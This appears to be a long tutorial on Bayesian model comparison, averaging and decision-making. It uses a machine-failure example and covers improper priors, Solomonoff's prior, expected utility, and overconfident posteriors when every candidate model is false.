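A scientist who wants to assume nothing about θ may try a uniform prior over the whole number line. This prior is *improper*, because its total probability is infinite whatever constant density c it has. That usually causes no problem in estimation, because c cancels from the posterior. But in a Bayes factor, c multiplies only the alternative's marginal likelihood, so the scientist can get any answer by choosing c.

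Approximating the improper prior with wider and wider proper ones doesn't help, because the Bayes factor for the null then grows without limit whatever the data. Mattei shows this with regressions of daily ozone levels in New York on wind speed, temperature and solar radiation. As the prior on the coefficients widens, the posterior probability that each variable matters falls until all three look useless. Robert doesn't find this paradoxical, because an alternative with a completely diffuse prior on θ gives almost no probability to any region the data could support, so nobody should choose it.

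Improper priors can be acceptable for parameters that all the models share, such as the noise level in a set of regressions. For other parameters, statisticians can spend some of the data on making the prior proper. *Intrinsic Bayes factors*, from James Berger and Luis Pericchi, update the improper prior on a small training sample, compute the Bayes factor on the remaining data, and average over possible training samples. Anthony O'Hagan's *fractional Bayes factors* use a fraction b of the whole log likelihood for training instead. In the example above, with a flat prior on θ, the fractional Bayes factor for no effect is

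(1/√b) × exp[ −(1 − b) z²/2 ]

and c has disappeared. For z = 2 and n = 100, a fraction equal to one observation (b = 0.01) gives 1.4, the same as the prior with τ = 1. But b = 0.02 gives 1.0 and b = 0.1 gives 0.5. The method removes an arbitrary constant that could take any value and leaves a choice of b, which is easier to discuss but still affects the answer.

Mattei notes that such methods take a lot of computation and work badly in small samples. The small-sample problem would arise with the machine if model B had a uniform prior on the log odds of failure. That prior is improper, and the posterior would stay improper after any number of successes, so the owner could not form a training sample until the machine had failed at least once.

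*Empirical Bayes* methods set the prior's width to whatever value maximises the marginal likelihood. Mattei reports very good results for them in linear regression, but they are a poor way to test a point null. A width of zero reproduces the null exactly, so the marginal likelihood at the best-fitting width is never lower than the null's, and the Bayes factor can never favour the null. Statisticians can also replace the log score with one that does not depend on c, or choose priors that give the models similar predictions before any data arrive.

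### Priors over the models themselves

Equal prior weights on all models make the posterior odds equal to the Bayes factors, but the weight each possibility gets depends on how the possibilities are divided into models. Suppose the owner splits model B into two models, one with failure probabilities below 0.2 and one with failure probabilities above 0.2, and gives each of the three models a prior probability of 1/3. Model A's posterior probability falls from 0.909 to 0.680, though the list contains no new possibilities.

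The problem gets worse as the list of candidate predictors grows. A regression can include or exclude each predictor, so 20 candidates give 1,048,576 possible models. Weighting these models equally puts 18% of the prior probability on models with exactly ten predictors and 0.002% on models with exactly one. A common correction gives each number of predictors the same total probability and divides it among the models of that size.

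The correction matters when researchers search for effects, because Bayes factors don't account for the search by themselves. Suppose researchers test 10,000 genes, none of which has any effect, with n = 100 and τ = 1 for each. By chance, about 310 genes will have Bayes factors that favour an effect. If all models have equal prior weight, each of these genes is more likely than not to be included in the model. Under the corrected prior, a model containing only one particular gene has prior odds of 1 to 10,000 relative to the model with no genes. To overcome those odds, a gene's estimated effect must be about 4.8 standard errors from zero. Chance would produce an average of only about 0.014 such results among 10,000 genes.

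Jeffreys and Dorothy Wrinch proposed a more general rule, the *simplicity postulate*, which gives simpler laws higher prior probability. This preference adds to the effect of the Occam factor. To apply the postulate, one has to define what makes one law simpler than another.

### Solomonoff's universal prior

Ray Solomonoff proposed an answer in 1964, which measures simplicity by the length of a computer program. Choose a universal machine, an idealised computer that can run any program, and feed it random bits. The probability that its output begins with the string z is

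M(z) = Σ 2^(−length of p)

where the sum runs over the shortest inputs p that make the machine print z, with length measured in bits. Each additional bit halves a program's weight. A program can use part of its input as coin tosses, so M covers probabilistic models too.

Suppose a program of k bits generates data with distribution P. That program contributes to M, so M(z) is at least 2^(−k) × P(z) for every z. Taking logarithms shows that M's total log score is never more than k ln 2 nats below P's. If P is the true process, the expected KL divergences of M's forecasts therefore sum to at most k ln 2 over all future observations. For a 1,000-bit program, that limit is 693 nats. Forecasting 0.6 for a fair coin adds 0.020 nats, so an error that bad could occur at most about 34,000 times on average. The guarantee requires the true process to be computable, so this is an M-closed problem with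 an enormous list of models.

In *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals*, Troiani and Murfet (2026) construct a single program for each model in a broad class of computable Bayesian models. The program's output probabilities match the model's marginal likelihood to within a factor of about 5 on data sets of any size. M therefore does at least as well as any such model, up to a constant that depends on the length of the model's description.

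The description length depends on the universal machine used to measure it. Any universal machine can imitate any other with an interpreter, so the probabilities from two machines differ by at most a constant factor, but that factor can be huge. A 100-bit interpreter allows a factor of 2¹⁰⁰, which is 69 nats of evidence. It takes about 3,400 tosses, on average, to get that much evidence between a fair-coin model and one that gives heads a probability of 0.6.

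*A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) illustrates the objection with a string of zeros. The simplest continuation is more zeros on a "natural" machine, but on a "gruesome" one it soon switches to ones. Without a principled reason to prefer the natural machine, the theory gives no reason to expect another zero. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) concedes that for any short string and any continuation, some machine predicts that continuation. For agents that choose actions, *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) cites a result by Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter that any policy can be optimal on some machine.

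Defenders reply that the differences become negligible with enough data, and that every method of inference requires such a choice. The second reply is hard to dispute. Even a prior that gives all binary sequences of a given length equal probability has a strong consequence: the next bit has a probability of 1/2 whatever came before, so nothing can be learned from the data. Solomonoff came to see the subjectivity as desirable and necessary. According to *Ultimate Intelligence Part I* (2015), he found an objective machine and dismissed it because it contained no prior information. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* recommends placing existing knowledge in front of the data, which lengthens the string and makes the choice of machine matter less. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) proposes that everyone agree on one machine with short interpreters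 for the languages people use, after which the exact choice matters little.

These replies show that the dependence is tolerable, but they mean accepting that any choice of prior requires judgement. A result that holds only with enough data is also little help to an owner with ten runs.

Nobody can compute M either. Estimates rise towards M(z) as every program is run for longer, but no general procedure can determine which unfinished programs will go on to print z, so the remaining error is unknown. No computable forecaster can match the guarantee for all computable sequences, because a short program can run the forecaster and always print whichever bit the forecaster gives the lower probability. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* argues that this undermines the appeal to convergence, because people have to use computable approximations, and those do not always converge.

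### What sensitivity analysis can settle

A sensitivity analysis repeats the comparison under a range of priors. For the machine, the prior most favourable to model B puts all its weight on a failure probability of zero and gives ten successes a probability of 1, so the Bayes factor in favour of A cannot fall below 0.904. Whatever the owner believes about B's parameter, ten successes can favour B by at most 1.1 to 1. The owner cannot tell from this analysis whether they favour A by 2 to 1 or by 10 to 1, because that depends on which failure rates the owner found plausible beforehand. *A Fully Specified Bayes Factor Range for Hypothesis Testing and Sensitivity Analysis* (2026) applies the same worst-case reasoning to case studies.

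Refitting the model at each prior width is slow for larger models. Bartoš and colleagues instead treat the width as another unknown and give it a uniform prior. The posterior density at each width is then proportional to the marginal likelihood at that width, so a single additional fit shows how the marginal likelihood varies with the width. In one of their examples, this fit took less than a minute, while ten separate fits took about 13 minutes.

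They apply the method to an experiment on whether smiling makes things seem funnier, in which 53 people smiled and 57 pouted. The data favour no effect at every prior width they tried, so there is no reason to argue about the width. In nine experiments by Daryl Bem that seemed to show people sensing the future, the Bayes factor for an effect exceeds 100 at almost every width, but it drops to about 1 or below across the range when Bartoš and colleagues add models in which journals publish positive results selectively. Varying the prior within the original four models could not have exposed this problem, because none of them included selective publication. Model checking is meant to find such omissions.

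## How should predictions and decisions be made while several models remain plausible?

After ten successful runs, the owner believes in model A to degree 0.909 and in model B to degree 0.091. The probability of a failure on the next run is 0.01 under A. Under B it is 1/12, or about 0.083, which is the unknown failure rate averaged over B's posterior. A failure must happen either with A true or with B true, so the probabilities of these two cases add:

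P(failure | D) = 0.909 × 0.01 + 0.091 × 1/12 ≈ 0.0167

For any outcome y and any list of models M₁, M₂, …, the same rule gives

P(y | D) = Σ P(y | Mₖ, D) × P(Mₖ | D)

Forecasting with this formula is called *Bayesian model averaging*. It requires only the rules of probability and a willingness to assign probabilities to the models. *Model Comparison and Occam's Razor* describes ideal Bayesian predictions as weighted sums of this kind.

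Mattei's one condition is that the quantity must mean the same thing in every model. The event "the next run fails" meets this condition, but a regression coefficient may not, because the effect of one predictor "with the others held fixed" depends on which other predictors the model includes.

The formula averages whole distributions, so disagreement between the models stays visible. *Bayesian model averaging* (Hoeting, Madigan and colleagues, 1999) estimates how wrist circumference relates to body fat once other measurements are known. The averaged posterior puts a probability of 38% on no effect and spreads the rest over a range of possible effects. A single model would have either set the effect to zero or shown only the range.

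### Why the average scores well

Suppose outcomes occur with the averaged probabilities p̄, as the owner believes. The expected log score of p̄ then exceeds that of model k's forecast pₖ by KL(p̄ ‖ pₖ), which is never negative, so no single model has a better expected log score than the average. David Madigan and Adrian Raftery published this result in 1994. For the next run of the machine, the average is expected to beat model A by 0.0019 nats and model B by 0.042 nats.

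Mattei calls the assumption behind this result strong. If A is true, A's own forecast beats the average by 0.0016 nats. Porwal and Raftery (2022), in *Comparing methods for statistical inference with model uncertainty*, explain that the guarantee holds on average over the prior, rather than for each possible truth separately.

A weaker guarantee holds without that assumption. The owner's average starts with half its weight on each model, so, by the same argument as for Solomonoff's prior, its total log score can't fall more than ln 2, or 0.69 nats, behind the better model's. Mattei also reports a bound by Pascal Germain and colleagues that does not require any of the models to be true. It sets a higher minimum for the average's predictive performance than for any single model's, although the average can still do worse. In *Model Averaging Is Asymptotically Better Than Model Selection For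 Prediction*, Le and Clarke (2022) identify conditions under which six kinds of average, including the Bayesian one, predict at least as well as any of their components when samples are large.

### How much averaging gains in practice

Porwal and Raftery compared averaging and selection fairly, under the same priors, using artificial data modelled on 14 real datasets. For each of the three priors that had done best in their wider comparison of 21 methods, they compared the model average with the single most probable regression. Selection did worse on every measure, including the accuracy of the coefficients, forecasts and error bars.

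Averaging several models can bring only small gains over using the best single one. *FBMS* (2025), which presents a software package for model selection and averaging, compares the two approaches on survival data using the C-index, where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect prediction. In four analyses with different sets of candidate models, averaging scored 0.666 against 0.662 for the best single model, 0.641 against 0.624, 0.687 against 0.686, and 0.687 against 0.683. An ordinary model with every predictor scored 0.643, slightly higher than averaging did in the second analysis.

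David Draper made a similar point in a comment on the tutorial by Hoeting and colleagues. In their study of a liver disease, 81% of the patients that averaging placed in the high-risk group died, compared with 75% for stepwise selection and 72% for the most probable model. Each percentage had a standard error of 5 or 6 points. Draper called this "hardly a rousing victory" and expected averaging to matter less when observations greatly outnumber predictors.

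Sekulovski, Bartoš and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Variable Selection and Model Averaging Methods for Logistic Regression*, tested 28 methods for predicting yes-or-no outcomes. The results depended on whether the data showed *separation*, where some combination of predictors sorts the outcomes perfectly and ordinary coefficient estimates can become infinite. Without separation, the best averaging method had 36% less error in its coefficients than backward stepwise selection, but its forecasts were only about 3% better. With separation, the same averaging method had 33 times the coefficient error of the study's reference method, while the LASSO, which shrinks coefficients and sets some to zero, had about a quarter of the reference error. Averaging with a prior whose width adapts to the data avoided most of the extra error, so the prior was largely responsible. Sekulovski and colleagues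 generated all their data from one of the candidate models, the setting where averaging has the most theoretical support.

With a sensible prior, the largest model alone may be enough. In *To select or not to select*, Riha, Lindgren and colleagues (2026) simulated a single predictor with a real effect of varying size and compared models with and without it. Averaging the two models slightly beat both over a narrow range of weak effects, but the larger model stayed closest to the best achievable score over the whole range. Choosing the larger model only when the Bayes factor in its favour exceeded 6 was especially prone to large losses, because that rule amounts to a prior probability of about 0.86 that the effect is zero.

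### Whether to run the machine

To get from forecasts to actions, the owner averages utilities in the same way:

EU(action) = Σ P(Mₖ | D) × EU(action | Mₖ, D)

This equals the expected utility under the averaged forecast, and the owner should choose the action for which it is highest. Hoeting and colleagues recommend the same rule whenever the real question is what to do and not which model to believe. Leaving the machine off is worth 0, and running it is worth:

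| Loss from a failure, L | If A is true | If B is true | Averaged | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | +0.94 | +0.50 | +0.90 | run |
| 40 | +0.59 | −2.42 | +0.32 | run |
| 80 | +0.19 | −5.75 | −0.35 | leave off |
| 120 | −0.21 | −9.08 | −1.02 | leave off |

At L = 80, an owner who selects model A and ignores B will run the machine, while an owner who averages the models will not, even though A has a 91% probability. Model A contributes 0.909 × 0.19 = +0.17 to the average and B contributes 0.091 × (−5.75) = −0.53, so the average is negative. An improbable model can change the decision when the outcomes it makes likely are bad enough. An owner who selects A will run the machine up to L = 99, but one who averages will run it only up to about L = 59.

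This hardly shows in the log score. Model A's forecast is only 0.0019 nats worse than the average, yet acting on it at L = 80 loses more than a third of what a successful run earns.

The limit also depends on the priors. If B's failure rate can only lie between 0 and 0.2 and the prior odds stay even, the limit falls from 59 to about 35. Ruling out the worst failure rates makes the machine look more dangerous because ten successes count much less against a model that predicts few failures than against one that predicts many. The narrower B therefore keeps a probability of 0.315, compared with 0.091 for the wide B. If the owner had instead started with the wide B and then learned that no machine of this make fails more than one run in five, B's prior probability would have fallen from 1/2 to 1/6, and the limit would be about 67.

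Selection and averaging lead to the same action whenever the averaged probability and the selected model's probability fall on the same side of the threshold. For this machine, that happens when L is below 59 or above 99. The two methods also agree once the models' predictions converge. After a hundred runs without a failure, B's probability of failure on the next run is 1/102, so under both methods, running the machine is acceptable up to about L = 99, even though B still has a posterior probability of 2.6%.

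Improbable models matter most for rare disasters, because there are few data to rule them out. Lawler and Shaby (2026), in *Bayesian model averaging of risk set probabilities*, average six models to estimate the chance of extreme fire weather, partly because scarce data make it hard to check any one of them. *Probing the Improbable* (2008) applies similar reasoning to safety reports on particle physics experiments. Suppose a report puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion, but there is a one in a thousand chance that its argument is flawed, in which case the chance of disaster is one in a thousand. The averaged probability is then about one in a million, a thousand times the reported figure. *Probing the Improbable* also considers a reader who is 90% sure that this correction is mistaken and that the report should stand. In this example, that reader's probability would still be about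 a hundred times the reported figure.

The argument does not prohibit dropping a pencil just because nobody can strictly disprove that doing so will cause a catastrophe. Only differences between actions affect a decision, and a catastrophe with no known mechanism is as likely to follow from holding on to the pencil as from dropping it. The worry that the argument prohibits too much has more force when someone claims that one particular action would cause enormous harm. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), an essay about assessing risks from AI, discusses this problem under the name "Pascal's mugging" and replies that the probabilities claimed in its own case are far from tiny. The general problem remains open because expected utility sets no minimum below which a probability can be ignored. Some people prefer rules that treat badly known probabilities differently from known odds, such as maxmin, which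 a later section compares with averaging.

### The value of finding out

The owner may be able to learn more before deciding. The *value of information* is the amount by which learning something before acting raises expected utility. At L = 80 the best available action is to leave the machine off, which is worth 0. Suppose an inspector can establish which model is true. With probability 0.909 the answer is A, and the owner runs the machine for an expected gain of 0.19. Otherwise the machine stays off. The inspection is therefore worth

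0.909 × 0.19 + 0.091 × 0 − 0 ≈ 0.17

and the owner should pay up to that much for it.

Information has value only if it could change the action. The inspection is worth nothing when L is below 11, because the owner would run the machine under either model, or when L is above 99, because the owner would run it under neither. Its value is greatest, at 0.36, when L is about 59 and the owner is indifferent between running and stopping. Free information never has a negative expected value for someone who updates by Bayes' rule and maximises expected utility, because they can always ignore it.

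Weaker evidence can be worthless, even on a question that matters, if no result would change the decision. Suppose the owner can try the machine once on a test bench, where a failure does no harm. One more success would raise the limit only from 59 to 63, so at L = 80 the machine would stay off whatever the result. Nine more successes in a row would raise the limit above 80, and a batch of nine tests is worth about 0.014, but an owner who values tests one at a time would never start the batch. Planning is harder still when the owner can test the machine only by running it for real, which is a problem for the study of agents that act in order to learn.

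### When to settle on one model

Sometimes people need a single model, and picking one is then an action with its own utility. Mattei gives two standard cases. If the reward is 1 for naming the true model and 0 for naming any other, the best choice is the most probable model. If the penalty is the squared error of a numerical forecast, the best forecast is the mean averaged over the models, which doesn't require selecting one.

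The owner's payoffs match neither case. The best model to act on depends on the stakes and is not always the most probable one. Suppose the control software has room for only one model. At L = 80 it should be B, which has a probability of only 9%, because B leads to the right action and A leads to a loss of 0.35. At L = 40 it should be A, because acting on B would mean leaving the machine off and giving up 0.32.

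Dropping a model can still be rational if it saves enough computing, measurement or explanation. At L = 40, any saving justifies dropping B, since the owner would run the machine anyway. At L = 80, the saving must exceed 0.35. A clinic might reasonably prefer a formula with three measurements that its staff can check by hand to a slightly more accurate average over thousands of regressions.

Joseph Kadane and James Dickey argued in 1980 that model choice should explicitly account for such purposes. Hoeting and colleagues agree in principle but find that few analysts do this, because specifying utilities is laborious and raises new worries about sensitivity. They accept Draper's suggestion that the body-fat analysis would benefit from weighing accuracy against the cost of collecting the measurements.

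When a smaller model is needed to reduce cost or make explanation easier, Riha and colleagues recommend *projection predictive inference*. The analyst first builds the best large model available, then looks for a small one whose predictions stay close to it. The large model still represents the uncertainty, so the analyst can see what is lost by simplifying. If a smaller model predicts better than the larger one that contains it, Riha and colleagues do not consider that a sufficient reason to simplify. They suspect that the larger model has a bad prior and suggest fixing that first.

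### Why maximise expected utility?

The calculations so far assume that a rational person ranks actions by expected utility. Three arguments support this, each with its own assumptions.

In Leonard Savage's theory, an act assigns an outcome to every possible state of the world, and a person ranks all the acts. If the ranking satisfies Savage's axioms, it is the same as ranking the acts by expected utility. The probabilities used to calculate expected utility are unique, and so is the utility function, except for the choice of its zero and unit. The axioms require that the person can compare any two acts and that the preferences contain no cycles. They also require that the value of an outcome does not depend on the state in which it occurs, and that the states can be divided finely enough to determine exact probabilities.

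The most disputed axiom is the *sure-thing principle*. If two maintenance contracts differ only in what they cover when model B is true, the owner's choice between them must not depend on what both provide when A is true. Maurice Allais found in the 1950s that many people violate this principle. They prefer a guaranteed million to a gamble with a 10% chance of five million, an 89% chance of one million and a 1% chance of nothing. They also prefer a 10% chance of five million to an 11% chance of one million. Removing an 89% chance of a million from both options in the first pair gives the second pair, so the principle requires the same preference in both cases. Savage initially made the same choices but, on reflection, decided they were a mistake. Others conclude that the principle is too strict, and cautious rules such as maxmin do not satisfy it.

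A betting argument supports averaging more directly. Suppose the owner holds the beliefs above but, having selected model A, uses its failure probability of 0.01 to price a bet on the next run. The owner will then sell, for $1.00, a ticket that pays $100 if the run fails. The owner will also buy two tickets, paying $0.91 for one that returns $100 if A is true and the run fails, and $0.76 for one that returns $100 if B is true and the run fails. A bookmaker who makes all three trades collects $1.67 and pays $1.00. If the run fails, the $100 payments cancel, and if it succeeds, no ticket pays, so the owner loses 67 cents either way. Only pricing the first ticket at $1.67, which matches the averaged probability of 0.0167, prevents this.

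The argument assumes that the owner will trade at these prices in either direction, and that bets that are fair separately are also fair together. It also assumes that someone can settle a bet on which model is true, which nobody can do for most real machines. Even if these assumptions hold, the argument constrains only the probabilities, so a separate account of utility is needed.

Abraham Wald's *complete class theorem*, from the 1940s, concerns plans that specify an action for every possible data set. One plan dominates another if its expected result is at least as good in every possible state of the world and better in at least one. Wald showed that if the states, data sets and actions are finite in number and plans may include random choices, any plan that no other plan dominates maximises expected utility for some prior. Extending the result to infinite problems requires further assumptions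 or the inclusion of limits of plans that maximise expected utility.

The theorem is a reason not to select a model and then act as if it were certain. Suppose the owner must decide before the ten runs how their results will determine which of four jobs to accept. Each job needs one further run of the machine. One has L = 98 and three have L = 4. An owner who acts on the more probable model will accept all four jobs after no failures and none after two failures. A plan that differs only in declining the L = 98 job after no failures and accepting the three L = 4 jobs after two does better on average, by about 0.003 if A is true and by 0.59 if B is true. The original plan was therefore a poor one whatever the owner believed about the models.

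Wald's theorem does not identify the right prior, however. An owner who was certain of A from the start and accepted all four jobs whatever the ten runs showed would have an undominated plan. The theorem also compares plans only in the listed states, so an undominated plan may still do badly if the machine follows neither A nor B.

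## What goes wrong when every candidate model is false?

Suppose the machine's failures come in clusters. A run that follows a success fails with probability 0.01, but a run that follows a failure fails with probability 0.5, because a jammed part often stays jammed. On average, one run in 51 fails, or about 1.96%. Neither model A nor model B can represent this pattern, since both treat the runs as independent.

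In 10,000 runs the machine will typically fail about 196 times. Those data favour B over A by more than 10¹³ to 1, and B's posterior for the failure rate is centred near 0.0196 with a standard deviation of 0.0014. At L = 40, an owner who trusts B will run the machine even straight after a failure, expecting to gain 0.20 when the true expected result is a loss of 19.5.

### The closest model

Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, worked out where the posterior goes in such cases. Let d(θ) be the KL divergence per observation between the true process and the model with parameter value θ, and let d* be the smallest divergence that any candidate achieves. Gelman and Shalizi (2010), in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, summarise the result in an approximate formula:

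posterior density at θ ≈ prior density at θ × exp{ −n [d(θ) − d*] }

As the number of observations n grows, the posterior concentrates on the values of θ closest to the truth in KL divergence, and the probability of any value further away shrinks exponentially. For model B, the closest value is the long-run failure rate of 0.0196, where the divergence d* is 0.028 nats per run.

The formula contains only the difference d(θ) − d*, so the posterior would be the same if every candidate were 10 nats per observation worse. The posterior ranks the candidates but doesn't show how close the best one is to the truth. Gelman and Shalizi add that the closest model may or may not give accurate values for the quantities a scientist cares about. Model B gets the average number of failures per year right, which is enough for estimating a repair budget, but it is badly wrong about the run after a failure.

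The guarantee in Doob's theorem does not cover the sticky machine, because a prior limited to independent runs gives that machine probability zero. Gelman and Shalizi write that a purely Bayesian agent in this position still thinks the theorem applies.

The posterior does not always converge even to the closest model. If several candidates are equally close, it may not settle on any of them, and Berk gave an example in which it never converges. *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* extends the analysis to models with infinitely many parameters. Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin (2013), in *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models*, show by examples that the usual starting assumption, a prior with some weight near the closest model, is not enough to guarantee convergence to that model.

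### Two wrong models of a fair coin

A fair coin gives the simplest example of a tie between false models. *The good, the bad, and the ugly* (Yang and Zhu, 2018) compares two models of the coin, one with a 0.4 probability of heads and one with 0.6. The models are equally wrong and start with equal prior probabilities, so one might expect their posterior probabilities to stay near 1/2.

Instead, each head multiplies the odds in favour of the 0.6 model by 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. The log odds take a random walk, moving up or down by 0.41 with equal chance at every toss. The average change is zero, but the typical distance from the starting point after n tosses grows in proportion to √n. Both posterior probabilities stay between 0.01 and 0.99 only if the number of heads stays within 5 of half the tosses, however many tosses there are.

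| Tosses | Data sets with both posterior probabilities between 0.01 and 0.99 | Odds for the leading model when heads are one standard deviation from half |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 27.2% | 4 × 10⁵ to 1 |
| 10,000 | 8.8% | 4 × 10¹⁷ to 1 |
| 100,000 | 2.8% | 5 × 10⁵⁵ to 1 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.9% | 10¹⁷⁶ to 1 |

Each model wins in about half of the data sets. Watching the odds as data accumulate would not reliably expose the problem either, because a random walk goes for long stretches without returning to its starting point. In about half of all long sequences, the model that leads at the halfway point stays ahead until the end.

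This would be very unlikely if one of the two models were true, because the chance that the data will favour a given false model over the true one by 99 to 1 or more is at most 1 in 99, whatever the models are. In 1,000 tosses of the fair coin, each of the two false models has a 36% chance of being favoured that strongly. A posterior probability of 0.99 therefore loses its usual guarantee when none of the candidate models is true.

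An exact tie is unusual, so Yang and Zhu also compare 0.42 with 0.6, and conclude that the method "becomes overconfident before it becomes reliable". The 0.42 model is closer to the truth, and the method eventually favors it. But at 1,000 tosses, the worse model still has a posterior probability above 0.99 in 14.8% of data sets. The chance of such strong support for the worse model exceeds 1% from 36 tosses to 11,611.

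This happens because the better model gains only 0.0074 nats per toss on average, while the random step at each toss is about 0.36. The total gain grows in proportion to n and the noise in proportion to √n, so the gain exceeds the noise only after about 2,400 tosses. If both models err in the same direction, with probabilities of 0.4 and 0.42, the average gain is the same but the random step is about a ninth as large, so the gain exceeds the noise after about 31 tosses. Yang and Zhu accordingly find no such problem in that comparison.

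### Good, bad and ugly comparisons

Yang and Zhu classify how the posterior probabilities of two equally right or equally wrong models behave as the data grow without limit. In "good" comparisons, the probabilities settle on one sensible value. This requires models that are identical or that overlap around the best-fitting value. For example, if the machine's runs really were independent with a failure rate of 0.05, and we compared the version of model B with a range of 0 to 0.2 to the version with a range of 0 to 1, the probability of the narrower version would settle at 5/6.

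In "bad" comparisons, the posterior probability varies from one data set to the next, however large the data sets are. Yang and Zhu compare two models of an unbiased balance, one in which it reads too low and one in which it reads too high. As data accumulate, both models estimate a bias close to zero and become nearly indistinguishable. If the models use the correct measurement noise, the posterior probability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so one model's probability exceeds 0.99 in 2% of data sets. If they use a third of the true noise, that share rises to 44%. This overconfidence does limited harm to anyone who looks at the estimates, because both are close to zero.

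The fair coin is an "ugly" comparison, in which one model receives all the probability and chance determines which one. This happens when the models are equally wrong but make different predictions at their best-fitting parameter values. It can happen even when the models have free parameters. Yang and Zhu find the same behaviour with two models that estimate the mean of some measurements but assume the wrong spread, one too large and the other too small.

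### Evolutionary trees

Yang and Zhu developed this analysis to explain a puzzle in biology. A phylogenetic tree shows the order in which species split from common ancestors, and biologists run Bayesian programs on DNA data to compare possible trees. The first such calculation, for five species of great apes, gave a biologically reasonable tree a posterior probability of 0.9999 from only 739 DNA positions. Probabilities of 100% have since become so common that many papers report only the exceptions. Yet different choices of species or evolutionary model can produce different trees from the same data, each with overwhelming support.

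To test their explanation, Yang and Zhu simulated four species that all split from one ancestor at the same moment, so that none of the three possible branching orders was right. In the simulation some DNA positions changed faster than others, but the analysis assumed they all changed at the same rate. The share of data sets in which one tree received more than 99% of the probability rose from 8% for the shortest sequences to 97% for the longest.

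They then simulated a tree with a real but very short branch, so that one branching order was correct. With 1,000 positions, a wrong tree received more than 99% posterior probability in 3.8% of data sets. This rose to 16.6% with 10,000 positions, fell to 9.7% with 100,000, and reached zero only with a million.

Some biologists suggest giving the simultaneous split its own prior probability, which corresponds to adding a fair coin to the list. This solves the simulated problem, but such a split may not be biologically plausible. Another proposal is to use a prior that favours shorter branches as the sequences get longer, so that it depends on the amount of data. Yang and Zhu report that both methods' results are extremely sensitive to the prior.

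A committed Bayesian can reply that the theory is sound and that the mistake was leaving out the true model. Yang and Zhu take this reply seriously but point out that three decades of work have already gone into better evolutionary models. Biologists will never have a perfect model, so an inference method that works only with one is of little use to them.

### When are model probabilities overconfident?

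Oelrich, Ding and colleagues (2020), in *When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?*, found similar behaviour in published research. One case is an economic model by Frank Smets and Rafael Wouters, which central banks widely use as a starting point. In the original comparison of nine variants, one variant received a posterior probability of 0.99, but Smets and Wouters kept using their base version, which received 0.01. Oelrich and colleagues repeated the comparison on 1,000 artificial data sets, each built by resampling blocks of the original data. In 35% of these data sets, one variant received a probability above 0.99, but it was not always the same one, and five different variants did so at least once.

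The other case concerns which brain region first receives the signal when people hear speech. Scans of 25 people gave one region a posterior probability of 1.00. When Oelrich and colleagues resampled the people, some samples conclusively supported another region.

If one of the models were true, resampled datasets would rarely give conclusive support to different models. Frequent conflicts of this kind are a reason to suspect that all the models are false, or at least that the reported certainty is too high. Resampling is therefore informative even though a strict Bayesian might object that only the data actually observed matter.

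To find out what drives the overconfidence, Oelrich and colleagues derived how much the log Bayes factor of two linear regressions varies between data sets. When both regressions assume the same noise variance, the formula is

Var(ln B) = r × ‖μ̂₁ − μ̂₂‖²/σ² + (r²/2) × ‖H₁ − H₂‖²

Here r is the true noise variance divided by the assumed variance σ². ‖μ̂₁ − μ̂₂‖² measures the distance between the two models' best approximations to the truth. With a weak prior, ‖H₁ − H₂‖² is roughly the number of degrees of freedom that the models do not share. Bayes factors are therefore most erratic when the models' best approximations are far apart, when the models have many degrees of freedom that they do not share, and when the assumed noise variance is too small.

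Suppose two regressions each have five predictors, with none in common, and their best approximations coincide. If the assumed noise variance is right, the log Bayes factor has a standard deviation of 2.2 nats, or a factor of about 9. If the true variance is four times the assumed one, the standard deviation is 8.9 nats, a factor of more than 7,000.

The formula does not directly include how wrong the models are, but very wrong models can differ more from each other. Regressions that share most of their predictors have little unshared flexibility, so ordinary variable selection should be less affected. The formula also implies that using a small set of sharply different models is risky, although analysts often choose such a set deliberately to cover the range of possibilities.

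### A regression that is slow to recover

The fair-coin problem disappears if the analyst allows every probability between 0.4 and 0.6, because the posterior then concentrates on 0.5. But filling the gaps between models is not always enough, as Grünwald and van Ommen (2014) show in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, using regressions whose coefficients can take any value.

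In their main experiment, the outcome depends on four predictors, each with a coefficient of 0.1. The candidate models use the first p predictors, for every p from 0 to 50, and all assume that the noise has the same variance everywhere. In fact, a coin toss decides whether each data point is ordinary, with noise variance 1/20, or "easy", with all the predictors and the outcome exactly zero. The model with four predictors is still the closest to the true distribution in KL divergence, and it contains the correct coefficients.

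When Grünwald and van Ommen left out the easy points and generated data that fitted the assumptions, Bayesian averaging worked very well. With the easy points, it favoured models with far too many predictors, forecast badly and underestimated its own errors. It recovered only at very large sample sizes, and needed even more data with 100 candidate predictors than with 50. This suggests that it would never recover with infinitely many candidates. Grünwald and van Ommen do not prove this for regression, but Grünwald and John Langford had already proved a similar failure for a more artificial classification problem.

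The easy points do harm because they favor the wrong kind of flexibility. A posterior spread over many coefficients gives narrow forecasts where the predictors are zero, because the coefficients have no effect there, and wide forecasts elsewhere. This resembles the true pattern of noise, which no single regression on the list can represent. The posterior mixture can therefore earn a better log score than the closest model, even when its average forecast of the outcome is poor. Grünwald and van Ommen call this *hypercompression*.

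Their result is consistent with the guarantee that a Bayesian average's total log score stays close to that of the best model. In this example, the standard method works for someone who cares only about the log score, but not for someone who wants a small squared error. Grünwald and van Ommen admit that they chose a particularly nasty example, and leave open how often real data behave like this. A prior from earlier work by Adrian Raftery and colleagues avoided the failure at first, but not once Grünwald and van Ommen increased the share of easy points. AIC, BIC and several forms of cross-validation also had severe problems.

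### Learning more slowly

If false models make the posterior too confident, an obvious repair is to give the data less weight. *Tempering* raises the likelihood to a power w, called the learning rate:

tempered posterior ∝ prior × likelihood^w

With w = 1 this is Bayes' rule, and with w = 0 the data have no effect. Values in between give n observations roughly the weight of wn observations.

*Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (Jewson, 2026) reviews several ways to set w. Some choose w to match the information the analyst would expect to gain from the data if the model were correct. Others choose it so that 95% intervals contain the target value in about 95% of repeated samples, or to match the spread that results from randomly reweighting the data.

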